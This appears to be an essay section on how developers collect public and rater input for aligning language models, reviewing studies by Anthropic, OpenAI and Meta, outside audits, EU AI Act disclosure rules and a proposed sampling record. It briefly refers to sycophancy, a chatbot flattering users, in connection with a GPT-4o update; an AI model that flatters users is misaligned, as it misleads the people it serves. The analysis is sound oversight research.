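Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) presents the project as a response to growing agreement that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how language models behave.

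Participants voted on rules, not on prompts or responses. Voting on a rule lets people influence many cases at once, but it doesn't show whether those who approve the rule agree about what it requires. For example, one supporter of a rule to respect religious beliefs might want the chatbot to correct a mistaken claim about a vaccine, while another might want it to avoid contradicting the user's faith.

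For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four responses to each of up to 20 prompts and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so a study with more prompts on those subjects would probably have found less agreement.

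OpenAI selected the prompts in advance and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve principles from the Model Spec that the prompts covered, including fairness, empathy and expressing uncertainty. The list doesn't include the principle against sycophancy, although OpenAI published the study four months after the GPT-4o update. This may be because the researchers wanted principles on which people could reasonably disagree. But people might well disagree about when encouragement becomes flattery, and their rankings could have helped OpenAI learn where they draw the line.

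Participants could add something of their own by writing criteria for a good answer. After ranking the responses to a prompt, they rated six criteria that OpenAI supplied, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could then write and rate others. Nobody else in the study saw these additions. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion contributes to a response's score by

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

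A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one person's addition with the same average rating. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and warn that this version often reflects participants' dominant views.

The criteria contain information about people's preferences. In a follow-up study with new responses to 140 of the prompts, participants preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the prompts came from the original study, so the result is not evidence that they covered what mattered most to people.

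OpenAI also kept the final decision about changes to the Model Spec. An internal review accepted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't practical. OpenAI had a reason to keep this step, because participants judged individual conversations and might not have considered wider effects, such as how a permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation. However, OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

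Of the public projects described here, Meta's Community Alignment dataset gave participants the most control over cases, because its raters went on to ask their own questions. But Meta's researchers chose the model that wrote all the responses. A developer could give the public more influence over the sample by reserving part of its labeling budget for prompts that a representative panel nominates, and by letting the panel request kinds of response that are missing.

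### Ways to check from outside

The easiest check is for the developer to publish a sampling plan before collecting judgments, listing the prompt sources, topic quotas and filters it will use. Outsiders can then criticize the plan while there is still time to change it. However, they have to trust the developer to follow it, and they may overlook the same topics the developer did.

Expert advisers can help with those topics. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. These experts could recognize signs of distress that an ordinary rater might miss. But the company decided when to consult them, and advisers usually can't stop a launch.

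An independent sample is better for finding gaps the developer doesn't know about. Outside researchers collect their own prompts, pay their own raters and compare the raters' choices with the reward model's scores. They need access to the reward model, and to sample real requests at random, they also need users' conversations or a separate group of volunteers.

An audit can check whether a developer followed its plan if the auditor sees the discarded data as well as the final dataset. Without internal records, an auditor can test only the finished model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose such tests for public models, but they don't infer how any particular model was trained, and some of their predictions require private data to check. Audits work best alongside independent samples, because a developer can pass an audit by following a bad plan.

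The European Union's AI Act gives regulators some access to this information. Developers of general-purpose models must document where their training data came from, how they obtained and selected it, and what the model is designed to optimize for. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, although the Act exempts many open models from this duty. The accompanying voluntary code of practice includes a form that also covers the methods and resources used to annotate data.

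The Act's list of required documentation doesn't mention human comparisons by name. They seem to count as training data, but a developer might argue that it uses them to train a separate reward model, not the model it sells. The public gets less information than regulators do. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template covers both alignment and earlier training, including data from users' interactions. But developers mainly have to describe their sources, so they could complete the template without revealing which topics or kinds of response raters never saw.

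### How much to disclose

Disclosure lets outsiders notice omissions. Hitzig and colleagues published the list of principles, so anyone can see that OpenAI's public study left out the principle against sycophancy. But even a careful description may leave questions. OpenAI says each prompt had three responses meant to reflect different opinions and one from GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues describe generating responses from different viewpoints and then choosing four at random. A reader can't tell from the two accounts whether participants always saw an ordinary GPT-4o response.

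Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Prompts can contain medical details, names or business plans, and people can sometimes identify a user even after a program removes the obvious personal information. Preference data is also expensive, and a competitor could train on published data for free. Attackers could use a list of harms that a red team hadn't tested. If an auditor's prompts were public before the audit, a developer could train its reward model to do well on them.

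These objections are strong against publishing every prompt and vote, but much weaker against publishing counts. A table showing that 2% of comparisons concerned medicine, and that raters saw no clarifying questions about it, would reveal no conversations and would help little in training a competing model. A company could combine very small categories to protect users and give details about dangerous topics only to an auditor. Auditors could keep their test prompts secret until after the test.

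Companies already disclose similar details about their tests. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, which helps readers judge whether the model had trained on similar cases. But in the card's section on training data, OpenAI says only that it used diverse datasets and filtered them. In the equivalent section for GPT-5, it had at least named broad sources, including users, human trainers and outside companies.

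### What a sampling record should contain

The following list is a proposal, not an existing standard. A developer could publish the totals and let an auditor inspect the details.

- The source of the prompts, the dates they cover, and who was able to contribute.
- Every filter, quota and weight, with the number of prompts of each type before and after it was applied.
- The models, settings and instructions that produced the responses.
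- The rule for choosing pairs, and the share of pairs chosen at random.
- The number of raters, their languages and instructions, how many people judged each pair, and what other tasks they did.
- The comparisons that raters skipped or the team discarded, by topic and reason.
- How the prompts used to train the policy differ from those that raters judged.
- Known gaps, including topics left out on purpose.
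- Who approved the sample, what objections staff or advisers raised, and how the developer responded.
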